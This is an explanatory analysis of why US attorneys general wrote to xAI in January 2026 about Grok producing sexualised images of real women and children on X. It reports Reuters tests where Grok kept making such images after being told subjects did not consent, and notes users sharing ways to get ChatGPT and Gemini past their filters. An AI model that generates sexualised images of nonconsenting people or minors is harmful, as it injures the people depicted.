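# Why the attorneys general singled out Grok among AI image generators in January 2026

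## The letter of January 2026 and the events behind it

On 23 January 2026 the attorneys general of 31 US states, the District of Columbia and three US territories wrote to xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, about its chatbot Grok. For several weeks people had been using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and many of them had appeared publicly on the social network X. The attorneys general accepted that other AI tools can make such pictures and that ill-intentioned users share the blame. But they wrote that Grok "merits special attention" because of how xAI had built and advertised it, and how closely the company had tied it to X.

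Musk's standing objection, according to Social Media Today, was that other apps offer the same options and that regulators were not pursuing them as vigorously. So the letter has to show not only that something bad happened, which few people disputed, but also why this one company should answer for it first.

### Grok, X and the images at issue

Grok is a chatbot like ChatGPT that writes text or makes pictures when a person types a request. People can use it privately through an app and a website. Grok also has its own account on X (formerly Twitter), where any user can get a public answer by mentioning @Grok in a post. In January 2026 xAI owned both Grok and X. The following month xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and it later took the name SpaceXAI.

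A nonconsensual intimate image (NCII) is a sexual or undressed image of a real person made or shared without their consent. The term covers both leaked private photographs and fakes. Sexual imagery of a minor is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Making or distributing CSAM is a crime, and many states now extend that crime to AI-generated images.

A nudify tool is software that alters a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear undressed. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* describes a lawsuit that a 16-year-old girl filed in a New Jersey federal court in late 2025 against the developer of one such tool, ClothOff. She alleges that classmates used Instagram photographs of her at 14 to produce child sexual abuse material, and that paying customers could choose from a menu of pornographic poses.

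State attorneys general had been working against these tools for some time before they wrote to xAI about Grok. In 2025, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, a coalition of them sent letters urging search engines to steer users away from deepfake NCII and payment companies to refuse service to people who sell it. Those companies were intermediaries between users and the tools, whereas xAI made the tool itself and also owned the platform where the pictures were appearing.

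The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, was only partly in force when the letter was sent. It already made it a crime to knowingly share nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. Its requirement that online platforms remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request did not become enforceable until May 2026.

### From December 2025 to the letter

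In December 2025, xAI let users across X edit images with Grok. A user could reply to someone else's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and @Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Users soon began removing the clothing from pictures of women and children, according to The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after ‘avalanche’ of complaints* (2026).

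Scattered cases went back to May 2025, but the practice became a craze around New Year. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini, according to PhillyVoice's *Pa., N.J. attorneys general join push to halt nonconsensual sexual deepfakes* (2026). Most of the people in the other images had not consented, and estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made in under two weeks run into the millions.

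xAI retreated in steps. On 9 January it limited @Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. On 13 January, eight US senators wrote to X and other AI companies to ask about nonconsensual "bikini" and "non-nude" images that the companies' products had made, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). Ten days later, the attorneys general responded to the same events by writing to only one company, xAI.

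California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, separately announced an investigation on 14 January. *Calif. to probe X's Grok chatbot* (Miller, 2026) identified it as the first by any US state. Two days later, Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that listed conduct he said broke California law and gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about it. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, also opened an investigation.

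Meanwhile xAI was talking to some of the other attorneys general. Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday took part in a meeting with the company and then co-wrote the letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026). The people who drafted the letter therefore had a chance to discuss the new safeguards with xAI beforehand. They thanked the company for the meeting, acknowledged the safeguards and wrote that they were "concerned that these efforts may not have completely solved the issues".

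Two Democrats and two Republicans led the group of attorneys general: Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, William Tong of Connecticut, Derek Brown of Utah, and Sunday. Jackson called the misuse "entirely predictable". He and Brown had set up a bipartisan task force on AI the year before, which first met only the previous week. *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from the North Carolina Department of Justice, lists all the signatories, which range from Vermont and Washington to Oklahoma and Wyoming. The three territories are American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the Virgin Islands.

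Accounts of the letter differ slightly on the number of signatories and the date. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026) lists 33 attorneys general and leaves out Delaware and South Dakota, presumably because those two signed late. Some newspapers date the letter to Monday 26 January, when several offices announced it, but the attorneys general had sent it on Friday 23 January.

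Nineteen states did not sign, including Texas, California and Florida, though California and Florida each took the matter up with xAI separately. California's influence is still visible in the joint letter. On 16 January, the California Attorney General's office had written in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) that people were using Grok's images to harass "public figures and ordinary social media users alike", and had then introduced the subject of altered pictures of children with "most alarmingly". Both phrases appear in the same order in the passage of the joint letter quoted in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*.

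### The argument for singling out Grok

The attorneys general numbered only two of their points, both in the sentence about "special attention". The rest of their reasoning is in other paragraphs of the letter, which CNHI's *Pa.’s Sunday joins AGs’ call on Musk’s xAI to disable chatbot* and Social Media Today quote at length. In total, their argument has five premises.

1. Others do it too. The attorneys general object to NCII "wherever it is made or found", they hold other companies "also responsible" for allowing it, and they acknowledge the "bad actors" who use these tools.
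2. Grok "promoted and facilitated the production and public dissemination of such images".
3. Grok "made it all as easy as the click of a button".
4. xAI is "a market leader in artificial intelligence", so the steps it takes "will establish industry benchmarks".
5. xAI is "unique among the major AI labs" in connecting such tools directly to a social network with hundreds of millions of users.

These reasons support two different conclusions. The attorneys general cite promotion and ease of use, which concern what xAI did, to argue that Grok "merits special attention". In a different passage, they cite xAI's market position and its link to X, and end by telling the company that its "actions are of utmost importance". Those two reasons concern what kind of company xAI is, and they would be true even if Grok had never generated an image undressing someone. A reader could accept that xAI matters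 a great deal to the industry and still doubt that it behaved worse than its rivals, or the other way round.

In the second premise, the attorneys general accused xAI of both facilitating the behavior, which means making it possible or easier, and promoting it, which means encouraging it. They wrote that Grok "seemed to be actually encouraging this behavior by design". In support, they noted that xAI had developed its text models to engage in explicit exchanges, given its image models a "spicy mode" (a setting from August 2025 that allows sexual content), and repeatedly used these abilities as selling points.

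From this the attorneys general concluded in the letter that the ability to make NCII "appeared to be a feature, not a bug". CNHI prints the verb in the past tense, which matches the sentences around it, but several of the attorneys general's own press releases, including Pennsylvania's and Maryland's, have "appears". The difference is small, but the past tense describes the product before xAI's restrictions of mid-January, while the present tense implies that those restrictions had changed nothing essential. The same releases nevertheless say that the restrictions seemed to have reduced the volume.

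The evidence came mostly from public reporting, and the Wisconsin Department of Justice, under Attorney General Josh Kaul, was the most careful to make that clear. Its *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) attributes the events to "media reports" and introduces the images of children with "it is alleged", while most of the other offices state the same claims as fact.

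Of the five premises, market leadership least explains why the letter went to xAI in particular. The attorneys general gave no figure for xAI's market share in the sentence that asserts it. Elsewhere they cited the company's spending, writing that xAI was "investing tens of billions of dollars into developing powerful AI tools" (quoted in the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children*, 2026). But Google, Meta and OpenAI were spending on that scale as well, and ChatGPT had far more users than Grok, so size alone would not have put xAI first. Size does support the sentence that follows in the letter, about the duty to "devote sufficient attention and resources" to preventing harm, because a company with that much to spend on building image models can hardly claim that it cannot afford to police them.

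The benchmark argument holds up better, though for a reason that has little to do with market share. The 35 attorneys general could ask other companies for anything xAI agreed to do. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* takes roughly this view, and tells readers to expect attorneys general to want the same protections from other AI platforms. On that reading, xAI's steps become the benchmark because regulators apply them to other companies. Grok was a convenient place to begin because the harm was recent and public and xAI was already in talks with the attorneys general.

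xAI was "unique" only in a narrow sense, in that its chatbot would join a conversation between users on X and answer there when one of them asked it to. This bears on the images because it meant a stranger's photograph could become a public fake without anyone leaving X. Well before the scandal, Futurism repeated a remark that an employee of a major AI lab had made to the Verge: "The Grok integration with X has made everyone jealous." Other companies also had both social media and AI products. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and MIDiA Research's *What does it mean for OpenAI to go social?* observes that X and Meta's apps were both competing with AI companies through AI products of their own. OpenAI had launched Sora, a social app for AI-made video, in the autumn of 2025 (Fortune, 2025), although a new app is far from having hundreds of millions of users.

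### The demands, and what a letter can compel

The attorneys general asked xAI to set out how it would do five things, which Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026) gives in the most detail. xAI was to:

- make sure that Grok could no longer produce NCII or CSAM;
- eliminate what Grok had already produced;
- suspend the users who had created it and report them to the authorities;
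- let X users control whether Grok can edit their content, including at least an easy way to stop @Grok from replying to their posts or altering their pictures at another user's request;
- ensure that its new safeguards actually reduced the production of NCII, both on X and in Grok's own app and website, and did not "merely place NCII creation behind a paywall".

The first demand covers more than nude images. The attorneys general counted images of people in bikinis, underwear, revealing clothing or suggestive poses as "intimate", which included a great deal of what @Grok had been posting, much of it not nude. They made a separate demand about existing images because disabling a tool does not remove what it has already made. xAI had created the tools and let them "run rampant for a time", they wrote, so "you must do more than disable their use." They also complained that X had failed to act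 on people's requests to take images down, which it would be legally required to do within 48 hours starting in May.

None of this bound xAI. An attorney general is the chief law officer of a state, district or territory and can investigate and sue companies, often under a consumer protection statute, a state law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A letter of this kind uses neither power, so it cannot force a company to answer, hand over documents or change its product, and ignoring it carries no penalty in itself. An investigation can go further. In a separate matter involving OpenAI, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that subpoenas were coming, The Capitolist reported. A subpoena is an order that a court can make a company obey. Bonta's cease-and-desist letter falls between an ordinary letter and a subpoena. It was still only a demand, but it named the statutes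 he thought xAI was breaking and set a deadline.

Kelley Drye described the joint letter as a use of the "power of the pen and press" and noted that most of the states behind it had announced no formal investigation. Attorneys general write such letters partly for the public, and partly because a letter can get results where the path to a lawsuit is unclear. A letter also puts a company on notice, so it can less easily claim ignorance later. In the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI* (2026), Tong said that the group was "prepared to pursue all available legal remedies should this online abuse continue".

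## What the attorneys general conceded about other AI tools and about users

The two concessions weaken the case against xAI in different ways, so each needs its own answer. If other AI tools make the same pictures, Grok may be no worse than its rivals. If the blame belongs to the users who request the pictures, no maker is at fault, and it hardly matters which tool is worse.

### Other tools that make the same pictures

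Other AI tools were producing nonconsensual sexual images before Grok was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI-generated sexual content as increasingly common and notes that nonconsensual content overwhelmingly targets women and girls. In January 2026, someone who wanted such an image could use a nudify tool, run an image model on a home computer, or try a mainstream chatbot.

Nudify tools were easy to find. Four days after the letter, Campaign for Accountability announced in its *TTP Report* (2026) that its Tech Transparency Project had found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make nonconsensual sexualised images of women. Android Authority adds that 38 of them were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a survey of the technologies behind AI-made nonconsensual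 intimate images, reports that people had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times and that the apps had earned $117 million. Many more nudify tools run as websites. The survey also cites an audit of 85 such sites, 62 of which relied on Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery.

Those figures don't measure how many images the apps produced. A download may lead to no pictures or to hundreds, and an app that can undress people in photographs may have other uses. After the first report, Apple and Google removed dozens of apps. A follow-up, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, put downloads at 483 million and revenue at more than $122 million, and found that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the lower total must have come from a different set of apps, and the two totals do not show a trend.

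Campaign for Accountability also wrote that Apple and Google had "a much bigger problem" with nudify apps than with Grok. The group was comparing two problems for the app stores. It had not counted the images made with either, so its statement doesn't show that the apps did more harm.

Open models are harder to police because their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download it, run it privately and retrain it on new pictures, including pictures of one particular woman. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how people use these models for NCII. It draws on 41 days of posts from a 4chan message board where users ask strangers to make sexual fakes for them, and identifies 24,105 items, about a third of them videos. Where an image could be attributed to a model, the open Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4%, and an open video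 model called Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos. More than half of the items showed people who were not celebrities.

The study was not designed to show whether Grok was a minor source, though its results may suggest that it was. Cui and her co-authors filtered out images that were not sexually explicit, which probably removed most bikini pictures. They also did not try to attribute the 2,363 images in which someone had altered the clothing in a real photograph, because detection software often mistakes such images for genuine ones. Those edits most closely match what @Grok had been doing on X. The collection also began on 27 January, after xAI had restricted the account. The study establishes that models that no company was supervising produced a large supply of explicit fakes, but it cannot show where Grok would have ranked a few weeks earlier.

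Once a developer has released an open model, no single organisation can prevent or monitor what people do with it, as Cui and colleagues point out. The attorneys general would therefore have had no obvious recipient for a letter like the one they sent to xAI. The board's users shared links to thousands of retrained models, and nearly all of the explicit ones were on one archive site. Other hosts had already deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, but they were still available to download.

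### Bikini edits with ChatGPT and Gemini

Mainstream chatbots are the most awkward comparison for the attorneys general, who could have sent the same letter to Google and OpenAI. Shortly before their letter went out, WIRED had reported that people were using ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. The U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), which eight senators signed on 13 January, describes one of the cases. On a Reddit forum for getting around AI safety measures, a user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for a version with her in a bikini, and another user made and shared one. The forum was later taken down for breaking the rules.

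Musk made the same comparison. Kotaku reported that he had begun reposting other people's ChatGPT images to show that it, too, would put adults in bikinis. His point about adults was fair, but it didn't answer the complaint about children. Google also had a problem in May 2025 with Try It On, a virtual dressing room that shows shoppers how clothes might look on them. When journalists uploaded photographs of famous men and chose women's clothes, the tool added breasts, and *Google’s New AI Puts Breasts on Minors—And J. D. Vance* reports that it did the same to minors. The journalists hadn't asked for sexualised pictures, so this failure differs from obeying a request for one, but it shows that xAI was not the only company to release an image tool with poor safeguards.

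The attorneys general were right to concede the point. The WIRED cases don't show how often ChatGPT and Gemini complied. According to the senators, users were exchanging tips on how to get past the filters, which suggests that the filters were stopping at least some people. Cui and colleagues found something similar on 4chan over the following weeks. They saw links to both Grok and Meta AI, but only a small number of cases in which someone had tricked a general-purpose service into making a sexual fake. CNN described Grok as having "always been an outlier" among mainstream models because it allowed, and sometimes promoted, explicit content. Supporting that judgement would require a test in which several chatbots receive the same request.

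### The Reuters tests

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, photographed themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to make the pictures sexually provocative or humiliating. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*.

The reporters invented a story for each picture, in which the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes one reporter who said the photograph showed a friend's sister, asked Grok to put her in a purple bikini and said they had not asked her permission. Grok made the picture. Another reporter, in London, said a male colleague was shy and self-conscious, had been abused as a child and "DEFINITELY doesn't consent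 to this". Grok made two images of him covered in oil and wearing a small grey bikini. It kept making sexualised images after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying.

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporter had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of them, the reporter had said the purpose was to degrade the person. Reuters then gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to make any images and usually added a warning about consent. Meta and OpenAI told Reuters they had safeguards against such requests, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not reply.

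The samples are small, and Reuters published no count of the prompts it gave to the rivals. Reuters also could not explain why Grok's rate fell between the two rounds. xAI might have changed the model or its rules, or the fall might be due to chance, which would produce a gap that wide at least one time in ten with samples of this size. The company answered detailed questions with its stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Across the two rounds, Grok produced no sexualised image of the subject in 24 cases, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them, so the failed attempts should not all be counted as refusals. Some of the other 17 ended with no response, a generic error or a picture of a different person, apparently invented.

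The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the tests don't show how the four chatbots would have handled those requests. The tests also began on the day xAI announced its restrictions on @Grok. If those restrictions affected the results, they made Grok look better than it would have at New Year.

A more important limit for the comparison is that the Reuters requests were about as easy to refuse as possible, because the reporters kept saying that the subject had not consented. Someone who really wanted a bikini picture of a colleague would leave that out. The Reuters and WIRED reports are therefore consistent, since ChatGPT and Gemini could refuse everything Reuters sent them and still comply with a cleverly worded request from a Reddit user. Reuters found that Grok failed an easy test that its rivals passed, and the WIRED report suggests that the rivals sometimes fail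 harder ones.

Even so, the easy test is revealing in this dispute. A company can plausibly say that it did not recognise a disguised request, but that is much harder to say when the user has explicitly written that the man in the photograph does not want this.

The attorneys general claimed that Grok deserved special attention compared with other AI tools, but they could not have relied on the best evidence for that claim, which Reuters published eleven days after they wrote.

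### Whether the users are to blame

Musk had been arguing that users were to blame since the first days of January. Soap Central's *We’re not kidding* reproduces a post in which another X user wrote that complaining about Grok's images was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", because the person holding the pen decides what it writes. Musk replied that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He posted this on 3 January, a day after India's IT ministry ordered X to remove obscene material, particularly material made with Grok, according to Rediff's *Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will...: Musk on vulgar content* (2026).

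Fortune (2026) reported that X's Safety account repeated the line and said that the platform removed illegal material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police where necessary. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* notes that the account did not apologize for how Grok worked.

Musk's emphasis then shifted. On 9 January he said that critics of X "want any excuse for censorship", according to The Independent's *Musk claims outcry over Grok deepfakes used as an ‘excuse for censorship’* (2026). By 14 January, Lawfare notes, he was saying that he knew of no naked images of minors. He also repeated his original argument that week, in a post quoted in Al Jazeera's *Musk denies knowledge of Grok producing sexualised images of minors*, writing that Grok makes images "only according to user requests".

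Users bear some of the responsibility. They chose the victims, and anyone who tries to humiliate a colleague by requesting a picture of them in a bikini has done something wrong, whatever software they use. The attorneys general agreed, and asked xAI to suspend such users and report them. Most state laws on intimate deepfakes also focus on individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 of these laws and found that the great majority target people who create, solicit or share the images, while only five explicitly cover the companies that make or run the technology.

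A user's guilt does not show that the maker is blameless, and comparing the tool to a pen is a poor way to judge whether it is. If someone buys a photo-editing program and uses it at home to paste a neighbour's face onto a naked body, the company that sold the program never finds out. Thousands of customers might do the same, and about the only way to prevent it would be to make the program worse for everyone else. If the same person instead takes the neighbour's photograph to a print shop and asks the assistant to paint her clothes off, remarking that she would be horrified, the customer is just as guilty. But the shop has heard the request and can refuse it without affecting anyone else, so if it does the work, it is partly responsible for the picture.

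Grok is much closer to the print shop. xAI's computers receive the request in plain language, together with an ordinary photograph of someone else, and the picture doesn't exist until xAI's software makes it. Musk leaves this out when he compares Grok with uploading. A person who uploads an illegal image already has it, and X's part is to find it and take it down.

Musk said in Grok's defence that it was programmed to refuse illegal requests. This weakens the analogy between Grok and a pen, because a pen cannot refuse anything. Once the maker says that its product refuses such requests, it is fair to judge xAI on how well the product does so.

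A rule against every bikini edit of a real person would block some harmless requests, because people edit pictures of themselves and of willing friends, and Grok cannot verify consent. This is the best defense of xAI, and it explains why a company might hesitate to adopt such a rule. But it does not help xAI much here, because the company announced roughly such a rule for @Grok within a few weeks of the craze and so evidently found the drawback acceptable. In the Reuters tests, the reporters had also given Grok the information about consent.

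Musk's promise to punish users also applied only to "illegal" material. The Take It Down Act covers "intimate" images, a term that *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* says people typically interpret to mean nude ones. Many of the pictures on X showed adult women in bikinis or underwear. The attorneys general counted all of these as intimate, but many might have fallen outside the Act, and a policy of punishing lawbreakers would have held nobody responsible for those that did.

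Where the law plainly did apply, xAI seems to have taken some time to act on Musk's promise of consequences for users. It eventually sued over child sexual abuse material that a user had made with Grok. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* says that Musk had until then declined to enforce the consequences he announced on 3 January, and describes the lawsuit as an acknowledgement that Grok could still make such material. Suing the user was consistent with what Musk had said all along, but the images had already been made, and Grok could have prevented them by refusing the request.

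### Whether singling out xAI was selective

The attorneys general had been writing to other companies for months, so Musk's complaint that regulators were pursuing Grok while leaving other image tools alone was mostly wrong about them.

| Date | From | To | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general | Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and other AI companies | Chatbots' conversations with children |
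| 26 August 2025 | 47 attorneys general | Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, plus payment companies including Visa and PayPal | Deepfake NCII |
| 13 January 2026 | Eight US senators | Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, Snap, TikTok and X | Sexualised but non-nude deepfakes |
| 23 January 2026 | 35 attorneys general | xAI | NCII made with Grok |

The letters of 26 August dealt directly with the nudify trade. In a passage that Ding and colleagues quote, the attorneys general complained that searches for terms such as "undress apps" brought up no warning and that search engines "quickly present users with direct links to deepfake NCII". They told the payment companies that sellers were displaying those companies' logos on the sellers' websites. Largely the same officials later wrote to xAI. The National Association of Attorneys General's list of signatories to the August letters includes 33 of the 35 offices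 that did so, all except the District of Columbia and the Northern Mariana Islands.

The attorneys general had also singled out a company before. Their letter of 25 August went to the whole industry, and the National Association of Attorneys General lists xAI among the recipients. But it followed press reports about Meta's internal rules, which 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* quotes as having allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. "Meta got it wrong," the attorneys general wrote, in the text published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). The bad press was about Meta in August and Grok in January, and each time they named the company that the reporting had exposed. Choosing targets this way is somewhat haphazard, since it depends on what journalists happen to find, but it doesn't look like a grudge against Musk.

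Still, the complaint that the attorneys general singled out Grok is partly right. They did not use either set of August letters to ask the makers of general-purpose chatbots about undressing people in photographs. The first set was about conversations with children, and the second went to search and payment companies. By 23 January the WIRED report on ChatGPT and Gemini was public, and the senators had already cited it. The attorneys general could have added Google and OpenAI as recipients or sent them a short version of the same letter, but they chose to write only to xAI.

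The senators instead put the same nine questions to all six companies, asking among other things whether each company's rules covered pictures that were suggestive but not nude, how it stopped people from making money from them, and whether it told the victims. They wanted answers by 29 January and asked the companies to preserve their internal records. This approach was not selective in Musk's sense. Oddly, though, the recipients were mostly companies that run social networks and did not include OpenAI, even though the report that alarmed the senators was partly about ChatGPT. Writing to six companies also meant the senators had to ask general questions. The attorneys general could ask xAI for a specific control that would stop @Grok from altering a user's pictures, which would not have applied to Snap.

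Officials with limited time have to choose whom to pursue first, and the choice is unfair only if they pass over someone who has done the same thing to the same degree. The evidence suggests that Google's and OpenAI's chatbots had done the same kind of thing, but apparently to a lesser degree. Grok complied with most of the Reuters requests and its rivals with none, and according to a researcher's count in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), @Grok was posting about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early January. That justifies writing to xAI first, but not waiting long to question Google and OpenAI.

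The case for choosing Grok over nudify apps is more practical. An app made solely to undress people is surely worse in intent than a general chatbot that does it on request. But the app's maker would have to close its business to comply with a letter, whereas xAI could drop the feature and carry on, so xAI was more likely to act. Legislation suits the apps better. In May 2026 Minnesota, whose attorney general had signed the letter to xAI, passed a law that forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it. According to Ding and colleagues, the law is aimed mainly at nudify apps, but the wording they quote makes no exception for chatbots.

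## Whether xAI encouraged the misuse

A company can be worse than its rivals at preventing misuse without wanting the misuse to happen. The attorneys general suspected xAI of something closer to wanting it, and wrote that Grok "seemed to be actually encouraging this behavior by design". That phrase covers four possible accusations:

- xAI allowed Grok to make sexual content.
- xAI advertised that Grok could make it.
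- xAI failed to stop people from using Grok to sexualise real people.
- xAI wanted people to use Grok that way.

Many lawful businesses do the first two, and the third could come from carelessness. The fourth is closest to the ordinary meaning of encouragement and is the hardest to prove.

### From explicit content to "a feature, not a bug"

In the passage that CNHI prints, the attorneys general take four steps to the conclusion that the ability to make nonconsensual intimate images was "a feature, not a bug":

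1. xAI "purposefully" built text models for explicit exchanges.
2. It gave its image models a spicy mode.
3. The result was "content that sexualizes people without their consent".
4. xAI used "such capabilities" as selling points.

The meaning of "such capabilities" shifts during the argument. The first two steps concern xAI's development of explicit conversation and pictures, which need not involve any real person, but the conclusion concerns sexual pictures of real people who never agreed to them. xAI could have advertised explicit content about invented characters and still regarded the undressing of real women as a fault to fix.

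A studio that makes adult films with consenting actors advertises nudity, but it may still sack an employee who films a neighbour through her window. Showing that the studio was in the business of secret filming would require further evidence, for example that its managers knew and let it continue, or that they hinted to customers that such films were for sale.

The attorneys general presumably intended their third step to supply that link. But they claim only that explicit features led to nonconsensual pictures, and a company can cause a result it never wanted. The California Attorney General's office had made almost the same claim a week earlier, adding that the result followed "unsurprisingly". That amounts to saying that xAI should have foreseen the misuse, which is a serious charge but different from saying that xAI encouraged it.

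### Explicit conversation and Spicy mode

The evidence that xAI deliberately allowed sexual content is strong, and much of it comes from inside the company. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. In spring 2025, xAI asked the staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing material. Soon they were listening to users' lewd conversations with Grok, some recorded in Tesla cars, and training it to take part in more. That summer xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion, with instructions that she was "always a little horny". Business Insider describes a female avatar that could strip on command and a chatbot that switched between "sexy" and "unhinged" modes.

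xAI's motive seems to have been popularity. Musk wanted people to spend longer with Grok and repeatedly championed a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. This supports the first step of the attorneys general's argument. But Ani is a cartoon character, so a user who flirts with her isn't undressing a real person.

Spicy mode bears more directly on whether xAI encouraged the misuse. xAI released it on 4 August 2025 as part of Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025) explains that users could turn a picture they had generated into a video by choosing one of four options, including Spicy. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy group, Spicy appeared only after the user had switched on a setting for adult content. The mobile app's age check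 was weak, asking for a year of birth with 2000 already filled in. Within three days of the release, xAI had made Grok Imagine free to everyone.

When the Consumer Federation and its allies tested Grok Imagine on 11 August, it offered Spicy only for pictures it had generated itself, not for photographs that users had uploaded. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) also reported some extra restrictions on content about real people. The protection had a large gap, because Grok Imagine could generate a convincing likeness of a celebrity and then undress it, as a reporter for The Verge found within a day of the launch.

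Even so, in August 2025 xAI was making some distinction between sexual images of invented people and those made from a real person's photograph. This counts against the idea that it built Spicy mode to undress real women. It also suggests that someone at the company had seen the danger and knew how to keep a sexual feature away from uploaded photographs, so xAI can't easily take credit for the restriction and also claim that it never thought of the problem.

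The attorneys general's third step also has a factual weakness. The pictures that prompted their letter came mainly from the @Grok account. Spicy mode was a setting in a different tool, so it could have led to those pictures only indirectly, perhaps through training. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to make it, but had relaxed that rule by summer 2025. Training on nude pictures probably makes a model better at producing nude images of people, but a model hardly needs such training to show someone in a bikini.

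### What xAI advertised

xAI had been advertising Grok's permissiveness since well before it released Spicy mode. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, pointed out in a lawsuit in November 2026 that the company had marketed Grok from the outset as willing to "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) quotes the line. On its own it is poor evidence about images. When Musk launched Grok in 2023 it only wrote text, and a "spicy question" most naturally meant a controversial one. xAI applied the same word to nudity two years later.

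The publicity for Grok Imagine was more direct. In a post since deleted, an xAI employee announced that it had "a spicy mode that can do nudity", and in another wrote that it would make "realistic videos of humans". Musk called the tool "optimized for maximum fun", according to *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025). PetaPixel complained that it "actively celebrates" its lack of guardrails, and Fortune observed in January 2026 that Musk was pitching Grok as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards. But PetaPixel also reproduced an early user's post in which the woman Spicy had "undressed" was described as "this AI model", so she was apparently not a real person.

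Separately, Musk announced a new feature on X on Christmas Eve and encouraged users to try editing images and videos, according to Padilla (2026). As she describes it, he was inviting them to edit pictures in general.

Before New Year, xAI had promoted both sexual content and photo editing, but no known advertisement combined the two. The attorneys general would need something like that to count nonconsensual images among Grok's "selling points".

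Baltimore's lawyers described the marketing differently. When the city sued xAI in March 2026, they claimed that the company had broken consumer protection law by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026). Both accounts may be true, since a company can market the same product to cautious buyers and to people looking for nudity. But people who chose Grok because it seemed safe were not responding to marketing that encouraged them to undress strangers in images.

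### The rules about real people

xAI's written rules prohibited the worst of what users did. In the acceptable use policy that took effect on 2 January 2025, xAI (2025) told users not to violate anyone's privacy, sexualise children or depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". The rule on children was still in place a year later, when Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) found that Grok's pictures of minors in minimal clothing apparently broke it.

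The 2025 policy did not cover most of the bikini craze, because it had no clause about undressing anyone and few people would call a picture of a woman in swimwear pornographic. By August 2026, the policy banned "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their pictures to show them in "an intimate or sexual context" (SpaceXSI, 2026; SpaceXSI is xAI's current name). The company had also removed the words "as you see fit" from the opening, where it had told users in 2025 that they were free to use the service as they saw fit so long as they followed the rules.

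A use policy is limited evidence here because it lists what users must not request, while the attorneys general were concerned with what Grok did when users requested it anyway. Better evidence is Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's request, which xAI publishes. According to Virginia's complaint, the prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that terms such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage.

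In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, Salvaggio (2026) picked out the sentence about "teenage" and "girl" in early January. He thought it might lead Grok to treat warnings about child abuse material as irrelevant to some requests. He also suspected that mentioning those words could backfire, just as telling people not to think of an elephant does. He did not test either idea.

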